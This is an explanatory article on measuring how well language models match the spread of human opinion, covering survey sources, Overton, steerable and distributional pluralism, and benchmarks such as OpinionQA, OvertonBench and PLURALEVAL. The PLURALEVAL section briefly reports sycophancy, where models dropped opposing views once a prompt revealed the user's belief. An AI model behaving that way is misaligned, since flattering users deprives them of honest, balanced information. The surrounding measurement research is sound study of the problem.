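# Metrics for matching language model answers to the distribution of opinion in a population

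## Survey answers, model answers and what it means to compare them

Distributional alignment is how closely a language model's answers to a question match a population's answers. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. To measure distributional alignment, researchers put opinion poll questions to a model, record how its answers spread over the options, and compute how far that spread is from the one pollsters found among people. The computation is short, but researchers differ over its inputs. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, trace part of the dispute over whether models can stand in for survey respondents to differences in how people measure alignment.

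### Closed questions and opinion distributions

A closed question gives respondents a fixed list of answers, while an open question lets them reply in their own words. Comparisons between people and models mostly use closed questions because everyone then picks from the same list and the researcher only has to count the answers. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the US polling organization Pew Research Center, recommends a list that covers every reasonable answer without overlap and usually has no more than four or five options. If the list is complete and its options don't overlap, each respondent fits exactly one option, and the shares of respondents choosing each option add up to one.

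The answer options in a survey question can be ordered, like "excellent, good, only fair, poor", or unordered, like a list of issues that might have decided someone's vote (the economy, health care, a war). Pew shuffles many unordered lists for each respondent, since people who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick items near the top. It generally keeps ordered lists in sequence, or reverses them for half the sample, because the sequence helps people place themselves on the scale. When comparing distributions, order adds information that unordered lists lack, because a person who answers "good" disagrees less with "excellent" than a person who answers "poor" does.

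The opinion distribution of a population on a question is the list of shares that choose each answer. Take a poll item on how much people worry about some danger, with the options "a lot", "some", "a little" and "not at all". If 1,000 people answer and 400, 300, 200 and 100 of them choose the four options in that order, the opinion distribution is

p = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10).

Shorter summaries of the same answers lose much of the information in the four shares. The most common answer is "a lot", yet 60 percent of respondents chose something else. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the average is exactly 2, or "some". A population in which everyone answers "some" has the same average, although its four shares are different.

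The US file of the World Values Survey (2024), part of an international research program on values and beliefs, includes a question on how much people worry about a civil war. Of 2,596 respondents, 327 chose "very much", 588 "a great deal", 1,013 "not much" and 647 "not at all", while 21 gave no answer. The opinion distribution among those who answered is roughly (0.13, 0.23, 0.39, 0.25), before any statistical adjustment of the sample.

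The distribution of answers to a survey question depends on its wording and the options offered. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the question listed five options including the economy, 58 percent chose the economy. Without the list, 35 percent named it, and 43 percent gave an answer that was not among the five. Wording can shift answers as much as the list does. In January 2003, according to Pew Research Center, 68 percent of respondents favored military action in Iraq, but only 43 percent did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A fair comparison therefore gives the model the same wording and options that people saw. Even then, the human shares record what people answered in one survey, which is not quite the same as what they believe.

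### A model's answers as a distribution

A language model can also have a distribution over answers. Suppose a researcher gives a model the worry item with its options labeled A to D and asks for a letter. Before producing the letter, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the four letters. Rescaling those four probabilities to add up to one gives a list of the same shape as p. A researcher can also ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option. These methods can give quite different lists for the same model and question.

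Calling a model's answers its "opinions" is shorthand. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues use the term in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), but they do not regard models as having opinions of their own. In their view, the answers reflect the opinions of people who contributed to the model, including the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who rated model outputs, and the designers.

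The worry item has no answer key, unlike a question on an arithmetic or medical test. A respondent who worries a lot and one who does not worry at all both answer correctly if they report honestly. A grader who insisted on a key would probably pick the most popular option, and a model that always chose "a lot" would then get full marks while giving no weight to the answers of 600 people in 1,000. The target of the comparison is therefore the whole list of shares. This does not mean that a model ought to match them, since matching a population can mean matching its prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues offer their data set as a probe of model behavior and warn against optimizing for it indiscriminately.

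### Uses, and the choice of a reference population

One use of the comparison is auditing. A company that trains a chatbot for millions of people, or a critic of that company, may want to know whose views the chatbot's answers resemble. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) say they were motivated by the risk that a model that over-represents certain opinions will promote dominant worldviews and make people's beliefs more alike.

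Another reason to compare the two is that researchers have begun to use models as stand-ins for human respondents, for example to pilot a questionnaire before paying for a real sample or to populate a simulated community. A simulated sample is of little use if its answers cluster on one option when people's answers spread over four, even if that option is the most popular. A poor match is a practical defect in this setting, regardless of which views a chatbot ought to express.

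The comparison also tests claims of pluralism, meaning that a system respects disagreement among people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, separates three such claims: Overton pluralism (a response presents the whole range of reasonable views), steerable pluralism (a model faithfully adopts whatever viewpoint or group perspective someone names) and distributional pluralism (a model gives each answer as often as the population does). Comparing shares tests distributional pluralism most directly.

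All of these uses require a reference population, meaning the people whose answers the model is scored against. Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups, and argue that a claim of pluralism has no definite meaning until its author names one. The choice can greatly change the result. GlobalOpinionQA, the data set Durmus and colleagues assembled, includes a question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In the United States, 41 percent of respondents chose a strong economy, compared with 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia. No single distribution can be close to all three, so a model that scores well against Americans on this question must score worse against Russians. The same conflict arises within a country, as when Democrats and Republicans answer questions about guns so differently that one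 default distribution cannot match both.

### Where the human answers come from

Much of the US data comes from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew selects panelists at random, since 2018 by mailing invitations to a sample of residential addresses, and nobody can volunteer. Panelists answer online or by telephone, in English or Spanish, and many surveys go to only about half of them. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,166 panelists responded to a survey in late August 2026, giving a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the full sample. The target population was people aged 18 and older living in the United States outside institutions. A model scored against "the American public" on such data is therefore scored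 against a population that excludes, for example, people in prisons and nursing homes.

OpinionQA turns this panel into a test for models. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 of the panel's surveys, fielded between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy, race, family life and trust in science. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each survey. The researchers computed opinion distributions for all respondents and for 60 demographic groups, defined by attributes such as age, income, religion and party. They edited the questions lightly because each one is given to a model on its own. They restored the missing context in questions that referred back to earlier ones, and removed questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. The data set covers one country and one language, and its newest answers date from July 2021.

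The usual source for other countries is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The target population in each country is everyone aged 18 or over (16 or 17 in some places) who has lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. The World Values Survey asks most national teams for a sample as precise as a simple random draw of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries of under two million and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones.

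GlobalOpinionQA combines 353 questions from that seventh wave with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, which cover many countries, for a total of 2,556. For each question, it gives the distribution of opinion in every country where people answered it. A large share of the questions are about politics and policy. Meister and colleagues wanted less political material and built NYT Book Opinions, in which 346 annotators each rated 26 books from a pool of 235 on a four-point scale for how likely they were to read them. Each book has about 38 ratings on average, so its distribution is based on far fewer answers than the thousands behind an item in OpinionQA.

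### From a survey to a score

Every distributional alignment score involves the same steps. The researcher chooses a population and a set of questions, estimates the share of the population that gives each answer, obtains the model's share for each answer, measures the distance between the two sets of shares for each question, averages the distances over questions, and interprets the result. Each step involves a choice, and two scores are comparable only when those choices match.

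For some of their tests, Santurkar and colleagues used 500 questions on which demographic groups often disagree. Meister and colleagues used 100 of those 500, plus the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions with the most disagreement between countries. Contested questions suit a study of whether a model can tell groups apart, but the average result on them is a poor guide to results on ordinary survey questions, where groups may answer much alike.

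Estimating the human shares is mostly counting. If n people in the reference population answered a question and n(a) of them chose answer a, the share is

p(a) = n(a) / n.

Durmus and colleagues compute the country shares in GlobalOpinionQA this way. Some surveys supply weights, which make some respondents count more than others to correct an unbalanced sample. The researcher then adds up the weights instead of counting people, as Santurkar and colleagues do. The researcher must also decide how to treat people who refuse to answer or do not know. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distribution and compare refusal rates separately, whereas many items in GlobalOpinionQA list "DK/Refused" as an option. In the civil-war item, dropping the 21 people without an answer only moves the share for "very much" from 12.6 to 12.7 percent, but the choice would matter much more on a question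 that a fifth of respondents decline to answer. Whatever the rule, the shares are estimates from a sample, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that the true shares remain uncertain.

The model's shares depend on the prompt as well as on the method of extracting them. A researcher can ask the question alone, which shows the model's default answers, or first tell the model whose answers to give. Durmus and colleagues did both, using the second approach to ask how someone from a named country would respond. Scores for default and instructed answers measure different things, even when the human data are identical.

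Next comes the distance, a number that is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they diverge. OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and the benchmark by Meister and colleagues each use a different one. To get a single score, researchers then average. If s(i) is the similarity between human and model shares on question i, and there are k questions, the score is

S = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(k)] / k.

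Meister and colleagues also average over demographic groups. Such an average can be the same for a model that is moderately wrong everywhere and one that is exactly right on half the questions and badly wrong on the rest.

The scores in the two 2023 papers rise toward 1 as the match improves, while the score in Meister and colleagues falls toward 0. Even when the direction is clear, a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a reference point. Santurkar and colleagues compare their models' scores with the agreement between human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Meister and colleagues use several baselines, including one that gives every option the same share, which for the worry item would be (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A model that does no better than this baseline has shown no knowledge of how people answer, even if its score looks good.

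## Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A model may give each answer as often as a population does, yet leave out most views when it writes a full reply, or fail when a user asks it to answer as one group would. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines these abilities separately. In the formulas below, x is a question, y an answer and M a model.

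### The three definitions

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They also allow restrictions from above, such as safety rules. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers:

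W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output presents the whole window, M(x) = W(x). A reply fails if it gives only one answer from the window or includes an answer from outside it. Once an answer is in the window, its popularity makes no difference.

Steerable pluralism needs a set of attributes that a user may ask the model to represent, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. The model receives a question x and one attribute a. It is steerably pluralistic if its response, M(x, a), faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it.

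Distributional pluralism needs a reference population G. For every answer y, the model must be as likely to give y as the population is:

P(M answers y to x) = share of G that answers y to x.

This is the only one of the definitions that makes frequencies part of the target in every case.

### One question, three tests

In the earlier worry item, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the population answer "a lot", "some", "a little" and "not at all". Suppose that half the population is over 50 and answers in the proportions (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), while the younger half answers (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15). The two average to the original distribution. Suppose also that all four answers are reasonable.

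An Overton-pluralistic reply would explain why some people worry a lot about the danger and why others worry less or not at all. It would have to include "not at all" even though only one person in ten chooses it. A steerable model told to answer as people over 50 do would choose "a lot" 60 percent of the time. A distributionally pluralistic model without that instruction would choose it 40 percent of the time.

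A model could always reply with a single letter, drawn with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and ignore any instruction about whose view to take. It would pass the distributional test perfectly. It would fail the Overton test because each reply contains only one of the four reasonable answers. It would also fail the steerable test, because a fifth of its answers would have to change to match the shares among people over 50.

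A model that always writes the same balanced paragraph passes the Overton test but fails the distributional one, because survey respondents each pick one option and do not all pick the same one. The two definitions therefore conflict on a single prompt whenever the Overton window holds more than one answer and respondents give one answer each. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions. A system can still aim for Overton and distributional pluralism on different prompts, by discussing the options for an open question and sampling one answer choice for a survey item.

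There is some evidence that training models to be assistants moves them from distributional to Overton pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a base version of Llama 2, trained only to continue text, with the chat version, trained further to be a helpful assistant. They collected five responses from each model to each of 434 questions on controversial topics, and had GPT-4 sort the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five responses to a question were more alike. But the study did not compare the variety of responses with a human distribution, and less variety is a loss of distributional pluralism only if people's answers vary more than the model's.

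Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with people's. For US answers in GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance (zero for a perfect match) was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 after further training. The other model families they tested also moved away from the US, Japanese and German answers, though some only slightly. These models are old, but *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) again found that current training after the base stage hurts distributional alignment, and that it can make models harder to steer with examples in the prompt. The paper also proposes a training method that improves both.

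### Scoring a steered model

Accuracy is a sensible score for steering when the attribute determines the answer. A strict ethical framework, for example, may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, so researchers can count how often the model gives it. A group of people seldom has a single answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which proposes a method for predicting national opinion, reports that no answer has more than 60 percent support in 56.8 percent of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. For those pairs, accuracy against the most popular answer would leave out at least 40 percent of people.

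To represent a group faithfully, a model has to reproduce the group's disagreements too. The target is then a conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of answers among people who belong to group g:

P(M answers y to x, given g) = share of g that answers y to x.

Steering a model to match a subgroup's distribution of opinion applies the distributional definition with the subgroup as the reference population. Steerability also requires one model to switch between many such distributions on instruction. A model that does this well may still have a poor default, since its answers without steering need not be the average of its steered ones.

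A good match with the group is not yet evidence that the steering worked, because the model may have been just as close without it. A large change in the answers is no evidence either. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the steered and the unsteered model with the same human data:

gain(g) = D(unsteered, group) − D(steered, group).

D is any distance between distributions. The gain is positive if the instruction moved the model toward the group and negative if it moved the model away. In the worry example, let the unsteered model answer (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and let the target be people over 50. With total variation distance, the share of answers that must move to make two distributions equal, three possible outcomes look like this:

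| Answers when told to represent people over 50 | Distance moved from default | Distance to group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The answers of the model in the last row shifted four times as far as those of the model above it, and ended up further from the group's answers than they began. The model treats a tendency among older people as a rule. An accuracy score would not distinguish the three, because "a lot" is the most common answer in every row.

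Researchers should report the gain with the final distance, because a model that starts very far from a group can improve a lot and still represent it badly. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) argues that even a good final fit does not show whether the procedure served the group, and it also measures what else the procedure changed in the model. Wu and Bodhwani also ask that the gain survive a rewording of the instruction and that the model's answers stay much the same on questions where the groups hardly differ.

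Giving a model a demographic profile often fails to bring its answers closer to those of people who fit the profile. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a profile that named, for example, a gender or a race. The researchers compared the ratings with those of human annotators who fitted the profile. Profiles moved 10 of the 11 base models closer to the annotators. Of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, five moved closer, two stayed the same and five moved further away.

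The average gain for these 12 was close to zero, but profiles brought the instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from Black and Asian annotators and from women. The largest loss, on offensiveness for the profile of a Black woman, was 0.087 on a similarity score from 0 to 1.

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the matching profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six human ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text often reflects only a few people's answers. The averages over thousands of texts are more reliable, and the researchers got similar results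 using only the most likely rating. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports a comparable failure in reward models, which score candidate responses during training. On OpinionQA, most unsteered models matched demographic groups better than their steered versions did.

Profiles can nevertheless help a model match a whole population. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate respondents to ten items from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.265 without profiles and 0.090 with full demographic profiles. Leaving out party and ideology raised it to 0.186. The full profiles gave a large improvement, but the comparison was with the pooled sample, so it does not establish that the simulated members of each group answered like the real ones.

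### Whose judgments define success

To see whose judgments researchers use as the standard, Wu and Bodhwani cross the three kinds of pluralism with their three classes of reference population and count how many papers test each combination. A paper enters the count only if it evaluates a model against the judgments of the people in question, so a demographic label in a prompt is not enough. *Demographic Pluralism*, for instance, builds its predictions from demographic groups but counts under countries, because it checks them against national answers. Of the 70 works in the review, 29 qualified, and some of these fill several cells:

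| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Six papers appear in both the steerable and the distributional row for the same class of people, which is expected if steering toward a group is itself a distributional test. The two empty Overton cells are a more serious gap. No qualifying paper tests a model against the Overton window of a particular country or subgroup, even though an answer that most people in one country find reasonable may be outside the window in another.

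The counts come from one review, and a single coder assigned the papers to categories, overruling some of their labels. One of the four Overton papers is labelled a study of distributional pluralism, but it measures whether a model covers the range of human responses, not how often each occurs. Keeping that paper's original label would reduce the Overton count from four to three.

### Three scores from one health benchmark

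Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, built a benchmark that tests all three kinds of pluralism in one field, health. They drew on existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas, and used a language model to pick out health topics on which people disagree. When human annotators checked a tenth of the items, they judged about 80 percent to be about health. Each kind of pluralism has its own items and its own score:

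- For Overton pluralism there are 1,649 short situations, such as "abstain from vaccination", each with a list of relevant values (here health, autonomy and the duty to protect others). The score is the percentage of listed values that a response covers.
- For steerable pluralism there are 15,340 situations and survey questions, and the score is accuracy in keeping to a named value or demographic group.
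- For distributional pluralism there are 1,857 multiple-choice questions, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the expected ones.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to respond as people prefer, can move the benchmark's scores in opposite directions. Shetty and colleagues tested eight models before and after this training. All eight trained versions covered more values, with coverage for Gemma 7B rising from 23.1 to 38.6 percent. But on the moral dilemmas in the distributional part, all eight trained versions were further from the target, and the distance for Gemma 7B doubled from 0.145 to 0.291. In the steering tests, accuracy rose for all eight models on survey questions but fell for five of them on situations that named a value. Since the items differ, the benchmark cannot show how one model handles the same question under all three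 tests.

Modular Pluralism, a method designed to make models more pluralistic, combines a main model with several smaller ones trained on the texts of different communities. Adding it to the eight trained models also had mixed results. The distance on the moral dilemmas fell for all eight, which is an improvement, but coverage of values fell for seven.

Two features of the benchmark weaken these comparisons. Coverage tends to be higher for responses with more sentences, so part of an apparent gain in Overton pluralism may come from longer responses. For moral dilemmas, Shetty and colleagues set the target to (1, 0) when the dilemma has a clear answer and to (0.5, 0.5) when it is ambiguous. Only the poll questions have real national shares as their target, although they describe the results on both sorts of question as comparable.

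### Objections to matching shares, and the choice of a target

One of the two main objections that Sorensen and colleagues themselves raise to distributional pluralism is that the model repeats harmful views in proportion to their popularity. If a tenth of a population holds a prejudice, a perfectly matched model expresses it in a tenth of its answers. They suggest matching the population only within the Overton window of reasonable answers.

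A model that exactly matches a target restricted to answers inside the window no longer matches the population. If the answer with 10 percent support in the worry item were outside the window, dropping it and rescaling the rest would give about (0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0), a total variation distance of 0.10 from what people said. Popular support cannot define the window here either, because prejudices can be widespread. Somebody has to exclude such a prejudice on other grounds, as the definition of a reasonable answer permits, and defend that choice.

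The other objection is that somebody must choose the population. The choice is obvious for a survey of one country, but a general chatbot has users all over the world. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and marginalized groups as candidates. It adds that social inequality shapes the distributions that surveys record, and that opinions change over time. Sorensen and colleagues reply that naming a population is difficult but necessary, because a measurement that left it out would be less precise about what it measured. They do not claim to settle whom a model should represent.

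Wu and Bodhwani offer a partial answer to both objections by distinguishing between describing opinion and deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should report a prejudice at its true frequency, because otherwise the estimate is wrong. A tool for public deliberation may give neglected arguments more space than their share of support. On this view, the objection about harmful views applies much more to using a population's opinion shares to decide what a chatbot tells its users than to using them to test a simulation.

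The right target therefore depends on the task. Distributional pluralism suits simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture. But one answer drawn at random in proportion to public opinion would not help someone who asks a chatbot whether to worry. Sorensen and colleagues also advise against such randomness where a company needs tight control over a model's behavior, as in customer support.

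Overton pluralism suits requests for advice on questions without a settled answer, because the user sees the alternatives before choosing. Its main risk is false balance, where a weakly supported view appears equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would restore the frequencies that Overton pluralism leaves out.

Steerable pluralism suits cases where the user has good reason to choose the perspective, such as help with writing or a therapy tool that follows a particular approach. The developer must decide which perspectives to allow. If the perspective is that of a demographic group, the developer should also measure how much steering improves the match with that group's real answers, since a demographic profile alone may produce a stereotype.

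## Scoring whether a response covers the range of views

A survey question lists its possible answers in advance, but a written reply can contain views that aren't on the list. To score Overton pluralism, a researcher therefore has to find out which views people hold on a question and then identify which of them the reply presents.

### Coverage and validity

Most methods follow the same steps, though they carry them out very differently:

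1. Collect views, by asking people to answer the question in their own words or by taking comments from an existing discussion.
2. Group the answers, so that fifty wordings of one view count once. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and clustering the answers by similarity of meaning.
3. Decide which groups count as reasonable views, for example by requiring a minimum number of people.
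4. Detect which of these views the reply contains. The judge can be a person who holds the view, or another model.
5. Count the matches.

Wu and Bodhwani derive two scores from the count. Let H be the set of views that people hold and R the set of views in the reply. Then

coverage = (number of views in both H and R) / (number of views in H)

validity = (number of views in both H and R) / (number of views in R).

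Suppose the worry item becomes an open question, "How worried should people be about this danger?", and the answers form five groups:

| View | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A. The danger is serious and growing | 40% |
| B. It is real, but the authorities can manage it | 25% |
| C. Other problems deserve the worry more | 20% |
| D. Worry is pointless because nobody can prevent it | 10% |
| E. The media invented it | 5% |

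A reply presents views A, B and D and adds a fourth, that the danger would do the country good, which nobody in the sample believes. It contains three of the five views in the sample, so its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60. People in the sample hold three of its four views, so its validity is 3/4, or 0.75.

Either score is easy to inflate when used alone. A reply that lists fifty views might include all five, for a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.10, while a reply that presents only A has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.20. Wu and Bodhwani also want duplicates removed. If the reply put A in three different ways and the researcher counted each one, validity would rise to 5/6 even though the reply contained no new views.

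A view scored as unsupported is missing from the sample, but people in the population may still hold it. If 2 percent of a population hold a view, a random sample of 60 people has a 30 percent chance of including none of them.

### OvertonBench: asking people whether a reply represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the people who hold a view judge whether a reply contains it. They recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 are on political issues such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 are on values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant received three questions, so each question had about 60 participants.

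For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view. They then read replies from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

A clustering algorithm groups participants who vote alike and chooses the number of groups separately for each question, on average 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. Participants agreed with 85 percent of the statements they saw from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups, so the groups hold different views but also overlap.

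A model covers a view if the group that holds it gives the model's reply an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of views a model covers, averaged over all questions, with every view counting equally. A weighted version counts each view by the share of participants who hold it. The scores below are adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions. The last column uses ratings predicted by a model instead of people's ratings.

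| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Political questions, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
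| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Most of the differences in the first column are too small to rank the models reliably, and only Gemma is significantly below average. The ranking also depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 has the best overall score but the worst score on politics, where o4-mini scores highest.

All eight models beat a hypothetical reply that covers exactly one view per question, which would score 0.17. Taking the best of the eight replies for each view would raise coverage to 0.69. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beats a reply that covers just the largest group, which would score 0.52. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people with the same view often disagree about whether a reply represents it, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach in a large group. If so, when a model scores 0.4, some of the 60 percent of views counted as uncovered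 may still appear in its replies, in a form that their holders found too brief or too weak.

The ranking of models depends somewhat on the cutoff of 4. With cutoffs between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the median rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64. At that value, about five of the 28 pairs of models switch order. The benchmark has no validity score, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for adding views that nobody holds.

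### Replacing the human judges

Collecting new human ratings for every model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. It received each participant's written view and some of that person's ratings of other replies to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

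Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The reported average rank correlation of 0.88 is much higher, but it comes from tests that each replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and kept those of the other seven. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking and first in the predicted one. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The same judge also scored three newer models, Grok-4 (0.35), GPT-5.1 (0.33) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19), but these figures are rough because no participants rated their replies.

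### Coverage and political neutrality

A reply can cover many views without looking neutral. Seven of the models and all 15 political questions also appear in Model Slant, a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which people judged which of two replies leaned further toward one US party. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a possible trade-off, since a single centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most people's views. That explanation is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that the two measures differ than that improving one worsens the other.

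### PLURALEVAL: views from online discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, avoid the cost of a new survey by using existing Reddit discussions. Their data set, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal conflict. Their scoring method, PLURALEVAL, splits each comment into single opinions, clusters the opinions within a thread and summarizes each cluster. A language model then judges which of the summarized opinions the response being scored expresses. The method reports coverage as recall and validity as precision, the usual terms in information retrieval.

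Mundada and colleagues' main finding concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a prompt revealed the user's belief, models covered fewer of the crowd's views and tended to omit opposing ones. A benchmark that asks only neutral questions would not detect this loss.

Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions, half of them matches, and agreed with 80 percent. Most of the errors were lenient ones in which the judge accepted a subtly different opinion on the same topic, which inflates coverage. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to all of them. It may not apply equally, though, since a long reply that touches on many topics gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match.

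One reviewer of the paper wanted evidence that people find high-scoring responses more pluralistic. The researchers replied that a person would have to know all the crowd's views to judge that. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view, but it needs new participants each time.

Another reviewer objected that part of the evaluation counts the views covered across several replies to one prompt, whereas a user sees only one reply. A model that gives only one view per reply, but a different one each time, could therefore reach full coverage without ever writing an Overton-pluralistic reply.

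### Entailment models as judges

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which introduced the multi-model method of that name, used one to count how many relevant values a reply expressed. The method improved coverage by up to 50.3 percent. Judges also chose the more pluralistic of two replies. Compared with a model simply prompted to be pluralistic, the method's win rate was 45.8 percent higher with human judges and 16.5 percent higher with GPT-4 as the judge.

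The VITAL health benchmark later used the same kind of scoring. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that these tests start from a predefined list of values and never estimate which views people hold. In the data set behind this work, a model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them, so a view the model did not write cannot count toward coverage.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used coverage as a training signal. They used the same source of perspectives but first had to remove many near-duplicates, which raised the share of samples free of redundancy from 48 to 91 percent. During training, the model lists its perspectives, and a second model scores how similar each one is to each reference perspective. A pair counts as a match if each is the other's closest partner and their similarity passes a cutoff. Each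 perspective can be matched only once, so a vague sentence cannot be credited with covering several views. The model receives a reward for the share of reference perspectives it matches, for avoiding repetition and for keeping to the required format.

The cutoff affects what the model learns, because a cutoff that is too low will match sentences that merely share a topic and one that is too high will miss good paraphrases. The reward also has no term for validity, so it does not penalize the model for a distinct perspective that no reference contains.

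Fu and colleagues then tested the trained models with an entailment model. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the average score was 27.2 when a prompt asked for several perspectives and 46.7 after training. The share of prompts that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 31.5 to 78.9 percent. The averages differ by a factor of 1.7 and the shares by a factor of 2.5, although both describe the same replies. Because the test is so similar to the training reward, it also favors the trained model. Fu and colleagues therefore ran evaluations with GPT-5.4 as the judge and on OvertonBench, and report that these support the improvement.

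Models may not identify views reliably. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on counting the distinct opinions in a text and matching statements to the opinions they support. The models tended to find too many viewpoints and to misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side. Such errors can distort both scores. Splitting one view into two inflates the number of views in a reply, and treating a concession as support can credit the reply with a view it mentions only to reject.

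### Did assistant training widen single answers?

Lake and colleagues used Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between distributional and Overton pluralism to ask whether assistant training loses information or gathers it into single answers. The chat version of Llama 2 presented both sides more often than the base version, but its replies were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. Its five replies to each question also had more words in common, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17 for the base version.

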